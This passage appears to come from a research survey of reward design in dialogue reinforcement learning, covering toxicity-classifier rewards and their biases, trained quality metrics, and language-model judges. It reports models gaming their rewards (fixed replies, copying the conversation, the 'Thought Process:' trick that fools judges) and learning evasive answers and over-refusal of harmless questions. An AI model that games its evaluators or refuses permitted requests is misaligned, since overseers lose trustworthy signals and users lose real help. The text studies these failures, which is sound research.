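The count is a useful check, but it isn't fully independent, because the classifier was trained partly to detect obscenity. It also doesn't show what the bot says in place of an insult. In the sample chats, a user calls the VHRL toxicity bot stupid and it replies "you're cute". In another chat, a user writes "you're an idiot", and the bot answers that it is in its sunroom a lot and "it's a big deal to me". When the user calls that reply stupid, the bot says it is sorry that they "had to go through that".

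None of these replies is toxic, so the reward does not penalize them. The bot has learned to avoid abusive words without learning how to respond to abuse. In one chat, the bot trained to sound positive also mentions the sunroom, answering "hello!" by saying that it spends a lot of time there and has a great time. Both bots started from the same base model, so the line may well come from that model and not from either reward.

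The thesis has some evidence that models of this period often failed to follow a conversation even before reinforcement learning. Saleh trained other small dialogue models by imitation, froze them, and tested whether a simple classifier could use their internal vectors to identify features such as the type of question a user had asked. The classifier did about as well with averages of ready-made word vectors. Shuffling the order of the turns in the training conversations lowered average accuracy by no more than about 2 percentage points. Saleh did not run these tests on VHRED, but a reward for inoffensive wording would be unlikely to teach a model to use context that it had mostly ignored.

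### From small recurrent models to large ones

VHRED is a small recurrent network, which reads text in order and carries a running summary forward. The Transformer that Saleh and colleagues built with comparable capacity has roughly 70 million weights, judging by its published dimensions, while large language models have billions. The Transformer's low rating has little bearing on current chatbots, which learn from far more text than the 109,000 Reddit conversations used here.

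Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the VHRL experiment on a large language model, so it is unknown whether planning a reply as a whole would still keep such a model from learning the repeated-question exploit, or whether it would learn a subtler one.

Later papers reuse parts of VHRL's design. *ArCHer* (2024) also works at two levels, but its upper level judges replies instead of planning them. It estimates the long-term value of each whole reply, and REINFORCE then trains the word-level policy to write replies with high estimated value. Researchers are still working on how to divide credit between replies and words. *VETTA* (2026), for example, combines a value estimated before each reply with values estimated at every token within it. *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (2024) is closer to VHRL because its model learns hidden plans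 from recorded dialogues and then improves them by offline reinforcement learning. For its self-play conversations, it replaces hand-built rewards with ChatGPT, which judges after each turn whether, for example, a distressed user feels worse, the same or better, or has solved the problem.

Later work has also combined rewards. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) trains language models for social tasks such as negotiation, and scores each utterance on several dimensions. It reports that scoring individual utterances and using several dimensions were both necessary for its results, and that the latter reduces reward hacking. Its main evidence is the models' score for reaching social goals in a simulated environment, a narrower aim than good conversation.

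Large models have learned exploits much like the old ones, even when a language model does the scoring. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained with a small language model as judge asked needless clarifying questions and repeated recent turns word for word. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of this behavior but led to other exploits. The same tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge, which the researchers had not used in training because of its cost.

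*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested whether longer conversations would reduce reward hacking. When a policy continues its own conversation, the scorer's input includes the policy's earlier replies, so the scorer could in principle lower the score if every reply starts with "Okay". Reward hacking continued, and the policy still put several questions into one reply, as it had when it was trained on single replies.

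## Toxicity scores as a training target

Saleh and colleagues' toxicity reward cut their model's swearing to less than a third of its earlier rate. Later projects made toxicity the main training target, and many took their scores from the Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered since 2017. It gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) counts 241 papers that use or study the service. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training text in 29.

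### What a toxicity classifier learns

To build a toxicity classifier, researchers ask people to label online comments and then train a program to predict the labels. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that its instructions to raters were looser, because either rudeness or the likelihood of driving people away was enough for the label. The link between rudeness and people leaving is also uncertain. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. If the same holds in chat, a reward for long conversations would conflict with a penalty for toxicity.

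Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) explain in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a toxicity score reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, so a text scoring 0.7 isn't necessarily more severe than one scoring 0.5. A reward based on the score can therefore penalize a mild but obvious swear word more than a cruel remark in ordinary vocabulary.

Classifiers also learn to associate toxicity with words that often appear near abuse. Suppose one comment in ten is toxic, and the word "gay" appears in 2% of toxic comments but only 0.2% of the others. Naive Bayes, one of the two methods in Saleh and colleagues' classifier, treats each word as separate evidence, so this word multiplies the odds of toxicity by ten. In an otherwise neutral sentence, it raises the odds from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of 53%.

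The numbers above are invented, but real classifiers have shown the same problem. Jigsaw's early models gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial test set and labelled comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to show how imbalanced training data can bias a classifier against identity terms. People's names can also affect the score. In an example from *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), "I hate Justin Timberlake" scores 0.90 for toxicity and "I hate Rihanna" scores 0.69.

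Text in African American English also gets inflated toxicity scores. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) give two reasons in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, drawing on a 2019 study led by Maarten Sap. Crowdworkers who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse. Many toxic comments also target minorities, so words about minorities become associated with the toxic label. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) adds that the mix of people who use a site could contribute. Outsiders can't tell how much each cause affects Perspective's scores, because Jigsaw did not document who labelled its data.

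The opposite error is to miss harm expressed in polite language. *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser, 2024) tested Perspective on balanced samples from two datasets. It correctly classified 91% of comments from a Jigsaw competition, which resemble its own training data. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements designed to test for implicit hate, it was correct only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a Hindi insult that scored 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97. They report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so a dialogue model trained on it would not be penalized for abuse later in a long reply.

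Both kinds of error matter more once the score is a reward. Under the formula given earlier, the best policy multiplies each reply's base probability by exp(reward/b), where b sets the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose the reward is minus the toxicity score and b is 0.1. If a harmless reply is wrongly scored 0.6, its probability relative to a reply scored 0.1 falls by a factor of 148. If a polite insult is scored 0.1, its probability relative to a harmless reply with the same score does not change.

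### Quark

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on scores for toxicity, sentiment and repetition. Their method combines reinforcement learning with the conditional training that See and colleagues had used. For toxicity it works as follows:

1. The model continues 85,000 prompts, and Perspective scores each continuation.
2. The program sorts all the continuations by score, splits them into five equal groups and gives each group its own label.
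3. The model learns by ordinary imitation from all five groups, with the group's label in front of each prompt.
4. The model writes new continuations with the best group's label in front, the program adds them to the collection, and the cycle repeats.

In use, the model always gets the label of the best group. Unlike See and colleagues' method, Quark also trains the model on its own attempts. The learning step maximises

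log p(text | prompt, label) − β × KL(original model ‖ new model),

where β is the strength of the penalty. This KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the earlier one. It averages over the original model's word probabilities, so it costs the new model most to drop words that the original would often use.

Lu and colleagues tested the models on 10,000 harmless prompts, with 25 continuations for each. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one continuation was toxic. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger version of GPT-2 predicts the text, and researchers usually read a low value as a sign of fluency. The last column is the number of different word pairs divided by the length of the text. PPO is a common policy-gradient method, used here with a KL penalty.

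| Model | At least one toxic in 25 | Perplexity | Variety of word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 with extra training on non-toxic text | 36.0% | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 14.27 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 12.47 | 0.80 |

Quark nearly eliminated high toxicity scores, with slightly worse perplexity and slightly less variety. It also worked on story prompts not used in training, where the rate of high scores fell from 61.0% to 1.8%. But perplexity is a weak check on a model that may have become evasive, because bland stock sentences are easy to predict.

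Perspective supplied both the reward and the toxicity figures, so the human ratings are the more independent evidence. Raters compared pairs of texts on the harmless prompts. They found Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of pairs and more toxic in 7%, and more fluent in 26% and less fluent in 19%. When they compared Quark with the model given extra training on non-toxic text, they found each less toxic in 12% of pairs, although Perspective's toxicity rate for that model was ten times Quark's. Most single continuations were probably harmless under either method, so raters had few differences to find. On the story prompts, they favoured Quark over that model by 16% to 10%.

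The KL penalty did little to protect variety. When Lu and colleagues removed it, the variety of word pairs stayed at 0.79 on their validation prompts, and perplexity rose only from 12.72 to 13.29. Learning from all five groups mattered far more. When the model learned only from the best-scoring group, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, so someone who looked only at the toxicity score would have chosen this version. But variety dropped to 0.43 and perplexity rose to 21.92. They suspect that the model overfitted to a narrow set of high-scoring texts.

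For sentiment, the reward came from a classifier trained on labelled sentences. The same classifier labelled 95% of continuations of neutral prompts as positive, up from 50%. Human raters also found Quark's text more positive than GPT-2's in 58% of pairs and less positive in 4%.

The repetition reward was the product of the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that were unique. Lu and colleagues compared Quark with the unlikelihood training of Welleck and colleagues, which penalises repeated tokens directly.

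| Training | Repeated word pairs | Overall human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.2% | 1.96 |
| Quark | 39.9% | 2.77 |
| Unlikelihood | 24.1% | 3.00 |
| Quark and unlikelihood | 18.8% | 3.87 |

With Quark, training on a repetition score improved people's opinion of the text, which Jaques and colleagues' repetition penalty had failed to do. Quark's model could generate new text and have it scored during training, while their bots learned from a fixed set of recorded conversations. Improvement was also easier for Quark because GPT-2 was continuing Wikipedia articles by always choosing the most probable next word, which is when language models repeat themselves most.

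### What detoxified models lose

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their models inherit Perspective's biases. Two earlier studies measured how such biases affect a model. Both relied on toxicity classifiers or the labelled comments used to train them, though neither used reinforcement learning.

To reduce toxicity in a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, Welbl and colleagues removed training documents with high Perspective scores, discarded toxic output with a separate classifier, and steered the model's word choices away from toxicity. Combining all three cut the chance that a harmless prompt would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 44% to 1%. People confirmed that toxicity had fallen and noticed almost no change in grammar or clarity.

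The automatic score became less informative as toxicity fell. After strong detoxification, people judged most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. With the strictest training-data filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted the toxicity scores using a set of texts that was half toxic. If three in four texts that score 0.75 in that set are toxic, only about one in 34 texts with that score would be toxic in a set where 1% are. A model still in training when only 1% of its outputs are toxic would therefore mostly be learning to avoid the classifier's mistakes. Welbl and colleagues say it is unclear whether pushing the score lower would reduce toxicity at all.

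They also measured how well the models predicted human-written text. The original model did about equally well on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors. Filtering the training data made it worse on both, especially on the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups they compared, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, even though the original model had predicted that text best. The original model was already worse at predicting tweets in African American English, and filtering widened the gap.

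Xu and colleagues compared tweets in African American English with versions in White-aligned English that had the same content. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions. With one steering method at its strongest, the ratio approached 400. With another method, perplexity doubled on harmless White-aligned tweets but rose by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

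Crowdworkers found that every detoxified model tended to change the subject when given the first half of a tweet in African American English, and that its text was less fluent than after a White-aligned opening. A user who writes in the dialect would get worse replies even without saying anything offensive.

The classifier can also mislead researchers who check for this bias. Welbl and colleagues prompted their most strictly filtered model with tweets, and Perspective flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the African American English tweets and 14% of the White-aligned ones. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, too close to tell apart.

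All four methods that Xu and colleagues tested had the problem, so they blame the biased labels rather than any one method. Reinforcement learning on the same labels would probably have it too, though neither study tested that.

### From 24% to 5% in a chatbot

Villate-Castillo and colleagues trained a small, 90-million-parameter version of the chatbot BlenderBot to be less toxic. They first taught it by imitation to respond better to offensive messages. They then gave it 1.5 million comments from a political board on the forum 4chan and kept those that led to toxic replies. They mixed these with comments that had not and used them all as prompts for training with PPO.

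The reward used three classifiers. Perspective scored the reply for open abuse, a second classifier scored it for implicit hate, and a formula combined the two scores to label the reply toxic or not toxic. If the label was "not toxic", a third classifier, ToxDialogDefender, classified the reply again with the conversation as context. A reply classified as toxic received a reward of −1, and any other reply received +1.

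On test prompts, the share of toxic replies fell from 23.9% to 4.9% in the best of three set-ups, and to 10.9% in the worst. Villate-Castillo and colleagues describe no toxicity classifier other than the reward, so they apparently measured the 4.9% with the same classifier they used to train the model. They report no human ratings. Some of the fall is probably real, but some may come from toxic replies that the classifier misses. The starting rate of 23.9% comes from prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies, so it is a poor guide to ordinary chat.

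### When the harm is in the context

If a user says that immigrants are vermin and the bot answers "I agree", a classifier that reads only the reply would give it a low toxicity score, because the reply contains nothing offensive by itself. If the bot answers "It's wrong to call people vermin", the reply contains the insult and may score higher. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that toxicity classifiers mistake objections to hate for hate. A reward that ignores context can therefore teach a bot to agree with abuse instead of challenging it.

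ToxDialogDefender was meant to solve this problem. When the BlenderBot model answered the 4chan comments, the reward function flagged 14.1% of its replies. About a third of these had passed the two classifiers that read only the reply. But nobody checked these classifications against human judgement, and ToxDialogDefender misclassified 13% of its own test examples. It had trouble with the case it was built for, a reply that affirms a toxic statement.

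Seeing the rest of the conversation doesn't always help in judging whether a comment is toxic. Villate-Castillo and colleagues cite studies in which context changed few of the labels people gave and sometimes made classifiers less accurate. Those results may not apply to a chatbot facing deliberate provocation, where the meaning of a two-word reply can depend entirely on the message before it.

### Evasive answers and needless refusals

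The BlenderBot model usually learned its best behaviour in the first 10 to 20 of 100 rounds of training. After that, its replies depended less on what the user had said and began to repeat one pattern: "I'm not sure what you're talking about. What do you mean by ... ?"

This reply is hard to fault with an automatic metric. It is polite and grammatical, and it earns the full +1 after any message. It would also earn the full question reward from Jaques and colleagues, and repeating the user's word in the blank could raise a similarity score. Villate-Castillo and colleagues checked quality with automatic scores for coherence and grammar, and both scores rose slightly during training that produced this habit. Counting how often the bot gives the same reply to different messages would have been a better warning.

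An evasive reply gets a higher average reward than a helpful one if the toxicity classifier is even slightly more likely to flag the helpful one by mistake. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 5% of good answers about religion and never flags "I'd rather not talk about that". If the reward is +1 for an unflagged reply and −1 for a flagged one, good answers average 0.90 and the refusal gets 1. Training would favour the refusal, mainly on subjects where the classifier makes mistakes.

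Researchers call the resulting habit over-refusal, meaning that a model declines harmless requests. Xu and colleagues mention an early case, the Microsoft chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam. A toxicity score can't detect this failure, because a refusal is not toxic. To measure it, developers have to ask harmless questions about sensitive subjects and count how many the model answers.

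### When less abuse is worth the cost

A developer may still decide to accept some of these losses, because a racist insult can hurt a user in a way that a dull answer doesn't. Human raters also partly confirmed the toxicity reductions in both Quark and Welbl and colleagues' study, and the average quality of the text changed little.

Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages, of which 10,000 are provocations. If training cuts its toxic replies to provocations from 24% to 5%, it prevents 1,900 toxic replies. If it also makes another 1% of its replies to the other messages evasive, it adds 9,900 evasive replies. The training is worth it if one toxic reply is worse than about five evasive ones, and many developers would say that it is. But it looks much harder to justify if most of the evasive replies go to people who write in African American English or mention being gay.

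Instead of training the model, a developer could put a safety instruction in front of every prompt. *UniDetox* (2025) found that this had limited success on one model of about 7 billion parameters, failed on two others and made the text much less varied. Training on a short synthetic text derived from GPT-2 reduced toxicity in all three models without a toxicity reward.

### The end of the Perspective API

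Anyone who uses Perspective as a reward will soon need a replacement. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

Perspective's scores were already unstable, because Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users keep the old version. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A dialogue model could therefore seem to improve between two tests without changing. To preserve a record, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts. Researchers can use these to make comparisons with past work, but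 not to score the new replies that a model writes during training.

Perspective's replacements also have problems. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, and its documentation warns that it marks swearing as toxic regardless of tone. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the model behind it can change, as Perspective's did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that classify text according to a written policy. A developer can keep a fixed copy of either one, but the results depend on how the developer words the policy.

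## Trained quality scores as rewards (2022–2023)

A toxicity classifier can catch an abusive reply, but it gives much the same score to a thoughtful answer and an evasive one. From about 2017, researchers trained networks that take the conversation and a candidate reply as input and score the reply's overall quality. This looked like a large improvement because most of the hand-built rules ignored the user's message or compared it with the reply only crudely.

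*Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) traces how these metrics developed. ADEM, one of the earliest, learned to predict people's ratings. It needed rated replies for training and a recorded human reply to compare each new one with. Later metrics such as USR and MAUDE need neither. They learn from ordinary conversations, for example by learning to distinguish the reply that actually came next from one taken from elsewhere. Such metrics can score anything a model writes, so they can also serve as rewards.

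The main reason to trust these metrics was that they correlated with human ratings better than word-overlap scores did. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, took 100 conversations from each of three datasets and collected replies from several bots and from the original human speaker. Three crowdworkers rated each reply from 0 to 2. The combined USR score had a rank correlation of 0.56 to 0.59 with these ratings, while the best overlap score in Liu and colleagues' study was 0.36 on Twitter. Other trained metrics did worse, and one had a correlation of −0.10 on PersonaChat.

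Mehri and colleagues call the correlation between such metrics and human ratings moderate. They doubt that correlation is enough to assess a metric, mostly because the ratings often come from studies that are too small or ask ambiguous questions. They list resistance to adversarial attacks as a separate goal.

Small edits could already distort the scores. Deriu and colleagues cite a 2019 test of ADEM, led by Ananya Sai, in which removing the punctuation from a reply raised its score 64% of the time. Such a test requires someone to think of each edit beforehand. Deriu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to search for the weaknesses.

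### Training Blenderbot against six scores

They started with Blenderbot and trained it by policy gradient on conversations from one of the datasets, with a single metric's score as the entire reward. They describe no KL penalty. Each run lasted 15 epochs of 500 updates. They did ten runs for each combination of six metrics and three datasets, 180 in all, and examined the run with the highest reward from each combination.

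Three of the six scores belong to USR. Its retrieval score measures how well a reply fits the conversation, its masked-word score measures how easily a language model can guess hidden words in the reply, and its third score combines the two. MAUDE was trained to tell real replies from false ones, and ATT was trained to tell human replies from machine-written ones. The last score comes from Blenderbot's own language model.

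In nearly every case, the model learned to copy the conversation, give one fixed reply to everything, or fill a template with the user's words. The table gives the results on DailyDialog, a set of conversations about everyday life. Deriu and colleagues also scored plain copying, whether or not the model had learned it.

| Score used as reward | Correlation with people | Blenderbot before training | Human replies | Plain copying | Learned strategy |
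|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, retrieval | 0.56 | 0.440 | 0.928 | 0.998 | 0.998 (copying) |
| USR, masked words | 0.14 | 0.426 | 0.409 | 0.811 | 0.505 (fixed reply) |
| USR, combined | 0.56 | 4.951 | 7.904 | 9.429 | 7.091 (template) |
| ATT | 0.15 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.435 (fixed reply) |
| MAUDE | 0.21 | 0.664 | 0.898 | 0.921 | 0.985 (fixed reply) |
| Blenderbot's language model | 0.20 | 0.096 | 0.183 | 0.233 | 0.239 (fixed reply) |

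The fixed reply for MAUDE was "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" In one sample, it follows a conversation about whether a manager has answered a request, and it scores 0.99 on MAUDE. The template for the combined USR score was "i'm not sure if i'd like to", followed by words from the conversation and a promise to let the user know.

In one example from Empathetic Dialogues, where people describe emotional experiences, a user said that a presentation had gone well and that preparing had made them more confident. Following a template, the model replied that it didn't think it had gained confidence by being so prepared, said it was sorry to hear that, and asked what the user meant. This reply had a combined USR score of 9.07, while human replies averaged 7.61.

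The learned strategy was a fixed reply in 13 of the 18 combinations, copying in three and a template in two. The learned strategy scored higher than human replies in 15 combinations. Copying alone did so in 12, and ATT was the only metric that did not score copying above human replies on any of the three datasets. But on PersonaChat, ATT gave a gibberish string of numbers, exclamation marks and swear words an average score of 0.81, against 0.002 for human replies.

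The retrieval score's correlation of 0.56 with crowdworkers' ratings did little to protect it from gaming. The crowdworkers had rated replies from people and from ordinary bots, which were not built to copy the conversation. A metric that counts shared words as a sign of relevance can do well on such a sample and still give a copied reply 0.998. The masked-word score probably also favours copying, because a hidden word is easy to guess when it appears in the user's message.

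The paper says that the trained model always returned its fixed reply, but its appendix shows this was only roughly true. In eight of the 13 cases, one reply answered at least 70% of the test conversations. In the other five, the most common reply answered 1% to 55%, and the researchers picked it by hand. On five of the six metrics, the human scores for DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues are identical to those of a bot that selects existing replies, so one row may be a copying error. The PersonaChat figures have no such duplicates, and the learned strategy also beat human replies there on five of the six scores.

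### An exploit that exists and an exploit that training finds

Examining the best of ten runs is a good way to show that a metric has a weakness, but it doesn't show how often training would find it. The other nine runs may have ended with lower scores and less extreme behaviour.

Training against a metric can also miss a weakness, which makes the metric look safer than it is. On DailyDialog, the template learned for the combined USR score got 7.09, below the human average of 7.90, and Deriu and colleagues remark that this score seemed "more immune" to the patterns their method found. But copying the conversation would have earned 9.43.

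In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied what determines whether a policy finds a flaw in the reward during training. Their policy solved maths problems, and a language model judged whether its answers were correct. They measured how often the untrained policy produced each of 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone bracket, and how often the judge accepted it. They called the product of these two rates "exposure".

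Suppose a judge accepts one trick 90% of the time, but the policy tries it only once in 10,000 answers. With 256 answers per training step, that trick earns a reward about once in 43 steps. Now suppose the judge accepts a second trick only 30% of the time, but the policy tries it once in 100 answers. The second trick earns a reward in most steps, so training will probably reinforce it first, even though the first trick looks worse in an audit of the judge.

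The experimental results were consistent with this. In the 12 main runs where the policy exploited the judge, the first trick it adopted always had the highest exposure, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six. The policy rarely found any trick on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model fell into the 14 categories, and three control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only after they mixed the tricks into the policy's earlier training data, and then only on hard problems, where an accepted trick was often the only rewarded answer in its group.

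A dialogue model may need less help finding exploits, because stock questions and echoes of the user are already common in its replies. Deriu and colleagues' metrics also give graded scores, so a reply can score higher as it gets closer to a trick, which isn't possible with a judge that only accepts or rejects. This may explain how Blenderbot reached ATT's gibberish, which it was unlikely to write by chance. In one sample, a slightly overexcited reply full of "hahaha" and exclamation marks already scores 0.12, about 200 times the human average on that dataset.

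A KL penalty might have prevented some of these exploits. MAUDE's fixed reply scored 0.985, against an average of 0.664 for the original Blenderbot. Under the formula given earlier, with a penalty strength b of 0.1, this difference multiplies the odds of the fixed reply relative to an average-scoring one by about 25, so a reply that was very rare to begin with would stay rare. With b at 0.02, the factor is about 9 million, which could make even a very rare reply common.

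### How an accurate scorer comes to reward bad text

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies three causes of such weaknesses when a network learns its scores from human labels: errors in the labels, accidental patterns in the data, and text unlike any in the scorer's training data. Its experiments all include a KL penalty. None of them uses dialogue, but the same causes apply to any trained score.

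They built a small Sudoku test for each cause, since a computer can check whether a grid is valid. A scorer learned to predict validity from labelled grids. A generator then took the first part of a grid, filled in the remaining digits and received the scorer's estimate as its reward.

To imitate careless labelling, they trained the scorer on a million grids and labelled 500 invalid ones as valid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The scorer was right on 99.3% of test grids, but it accepted all of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. Test accuracy could hardly have shown this flaw, because such grids made up only 0.05% of the data and the test grids had the same wrong labels. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7. Its average reward rose above 0.8, while fewer than 15% of its grids were valid. A generator trained by imitation on the same flawed data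 got 74.7% right.

Accidental patterns can do similar damage even when every label is correct. In the next Sudoku test, almost all the invalid grids repeated a digit among their last nine. The scorer reached 99.9% accuracy, apparently by relying on this pattern. The generator learned to avoid such repeats. Early in training, 92.8% of its grids with no repeats among the last nine digits were invalid, with an average reward of 0.98.

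Pang and colleagues found the same thing in Chinese-to-English translation. Experts marked the errors in a set of translations, and a network learned from these marks to predict which words were correct. The experts had marked 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") as correct, so the network gave ellipses nearly the full reward wherever they appeared. Eventually, more than three quarters of the translations contained one. Training with this reward never raised the BLEU score above 21.0, while the model trained by imitation scored 23.1. In another run, the model favoured the word "conduct" and wrote about countries that "conduct the evidence" of a virus. The researchers suspect that banning one such word would only push the model towards another.

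A scorer is unreliable on text unlike its training data. In the last Sudoku test, every training grid ended in 1. The scorer wrongly accepted 0.1% of invalid grids ending in 1 but 65.9% of those ending in other digits, and the generator's average reward exceeded 0.8 although fewer than 10% of its grids were valid. A similar problem arose with a summariser rewarded for staying faithful to its source articles. Its scorer's training data contained no summaries shorter than seven tokens, but more than 90% of the trained summariser's outputs had at most two, which left little room for unfaithful claims.

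This last cause best explains why copied replies got high USR scores. If a network was trained only to separate real replies from random ones, its training data probably included no replies that repeat the whole conversation. Human ratings of what the policy writes during training could fill that gap, while more ratings of ordinary replies would not. Pang and colleagues recommend repeatedly collecting ratings of the policy's replies, though they note the cost.

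In the Sudoku tests, the researchers generally chose the KL penalty strength that gave the highest reward. A developer who tunes by the proxy reward would do the same, but a stronger penalty might have limited the damage. In one of the translation experiments, however, repetition in long sentences remained a problem even with a large penalty. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments show such gaming happens in reasonable settings, but not how easily it happens.

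### Reading a rule and searching a network

Anyone who reads the offline question rule can see that "how how??" earns full marks, and the similarity formula shows that no reply can score higher than a copy. But nobody could tell from MAUDE's weights that a question about a car would score 0.99 after almost any message. People have to search for such replies, and they can't be sure they have found them all. One way to search is to run reinforcement learning against a metric before relying on it.

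Trained scores have an advantage over the rules because, except with ATT, the fixed replies that Blenderbot learned were grammatical sentences, which the question rule did not require. But good grammar also makes the exploit harder to notice, because "What do you like to do in your free time?" looks fine in a single sample.

Repairing a network is also less predictable than repairing a rule. A designer who adds a line to a rule knows exactly which replies will lose their reward, but a network has to be retrained on new examples, and it may learn something narrower or broader from them than the designer intended.

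### Language models as judges

Many researchers now use a general language model as the scorer. They give it a written description of a good reply, and it reads the conversation and returns a rating. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* tested this on DailyDialog, using versions of the same 3-billion-parameter model as the policy and the judge. The judge compared each reply with what the human speaker actually said next and scored it for similar meaning and complete information.

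The reward rose throughout training, to about 1.8 out of 2 for a version that reasoned before replying and 1.4 for one that didn't. Two annotators compared 100 replies from each model with the real human replies, without knowing which was which. The model won 36.5% of these comparisons before training, but neither version won any after training against the judge. Training the model to imitate the human replies instead raised its win rate to 47.25%.

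The trained models copied recent turns, as Blenderbot had, and also learned tricks suited to a judge with access to the right answer. They listed several possible replies in parentheses, so that at least one was likely to match, and wrote long strings of reassurance and restatements of what the user had said.

The researchers had checked their small judge against human opinion partly through a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. They report that Claude's ratings correlated above 0.5 with human ratings on both qualities, and that the small judge's ratings correlated above 0.5 with Claude's. But if each of those correlations is exactly 0.5, the correlation between the small judge and people could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. The policy's exploits also worked less well on Claude, but the policy had learned them by training against the small judge, and training directly against Claude might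 have produced others.

Training also produced a fixed reply in question answering. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a 72-billion-parameter judge that was given the correct answer to each question. By the end, 94% of the model's outputs were only the words "Thought Process:", and the judge accepted about 90% of all outputs as correct. The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.01. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one 0, the best policy at that strength multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by e¹⁰⁰, so the penalty would barely restrain the model.

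Larger judges were sometimes easier to fool. On one set of general questions, the judge from this experiment accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time, while a smaller model from the same family, with 7 billion parameters, accepted it 12% of the time. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the correct answer with their own solution instead of the one they are supposed to mark. Removing the question from the judge's instructions reduced the errors, which fits this explanation. The researchers also trained new judges on 20,000 empty opening sentences labelled as wrong. These judges accepted almost none of the ten worthless answers in the test, though a policy might still find others that they accept.

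*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) shows that a fixed reply can also fool a judge that compares or rates chatbots' answers to open-ended requests. One such reply, unrelated to any of the requests, achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0. The researchers designed it to fool the judge, so a policy in training might never discover this weakness.

Giving the judge an opponent's counterarguments may help. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), ordinary training against a judge raised the reward while accuracy fell, but training two models to argue against each other kept accuracy higher. Accuracy was measurable because the questions had known answers, which a casual chat doesn't have.

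Asking a narrower question may also be safer than asking about overall quality. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play patients, students and chat partners. The reward was based on a judge's assessment of whether each line fitted the character's description or contradicted an earlier line. Inconsistency fell by more than 55%, as measured by the same kind of judge that supplied the reward. The researchers had compared the judge's scores with human annotations, but a simulated patient who answers every question with "I'm not sure" would also contradict very little. The figure therefore needs support from people who talk to the trained characters or read their conversations.

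## Emotion scores and user reactions as rewards for large language models

A company with a popular chatbot can observe what users do after a reply, while a language-model judge can only guess how they would take it. In 2019 and 2020, Jaques and colleagues rewarded models for users' laughter, positive sentiment and long conversations, but they had only tens of thousands of exchanges to learn from, while companies now have millions. Others use language models to simulate users, which makes reactions as easy to collect as any other automatic score.

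### Keeping people talking on Chai

Chai Research runs an app with millions of daily users, who chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company tried to make these conversations longer. They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, in a version trained further on novels, because ordinary chat data had made its replies bland. A smaller network then learned to predict from the conversation whether a reply was a good one. Nobody labelled the replies by hand. The researchers took "pseudo-labels" from what users did:

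- Continuation: a reply is good if the user goes on to send at least a set number of messages.
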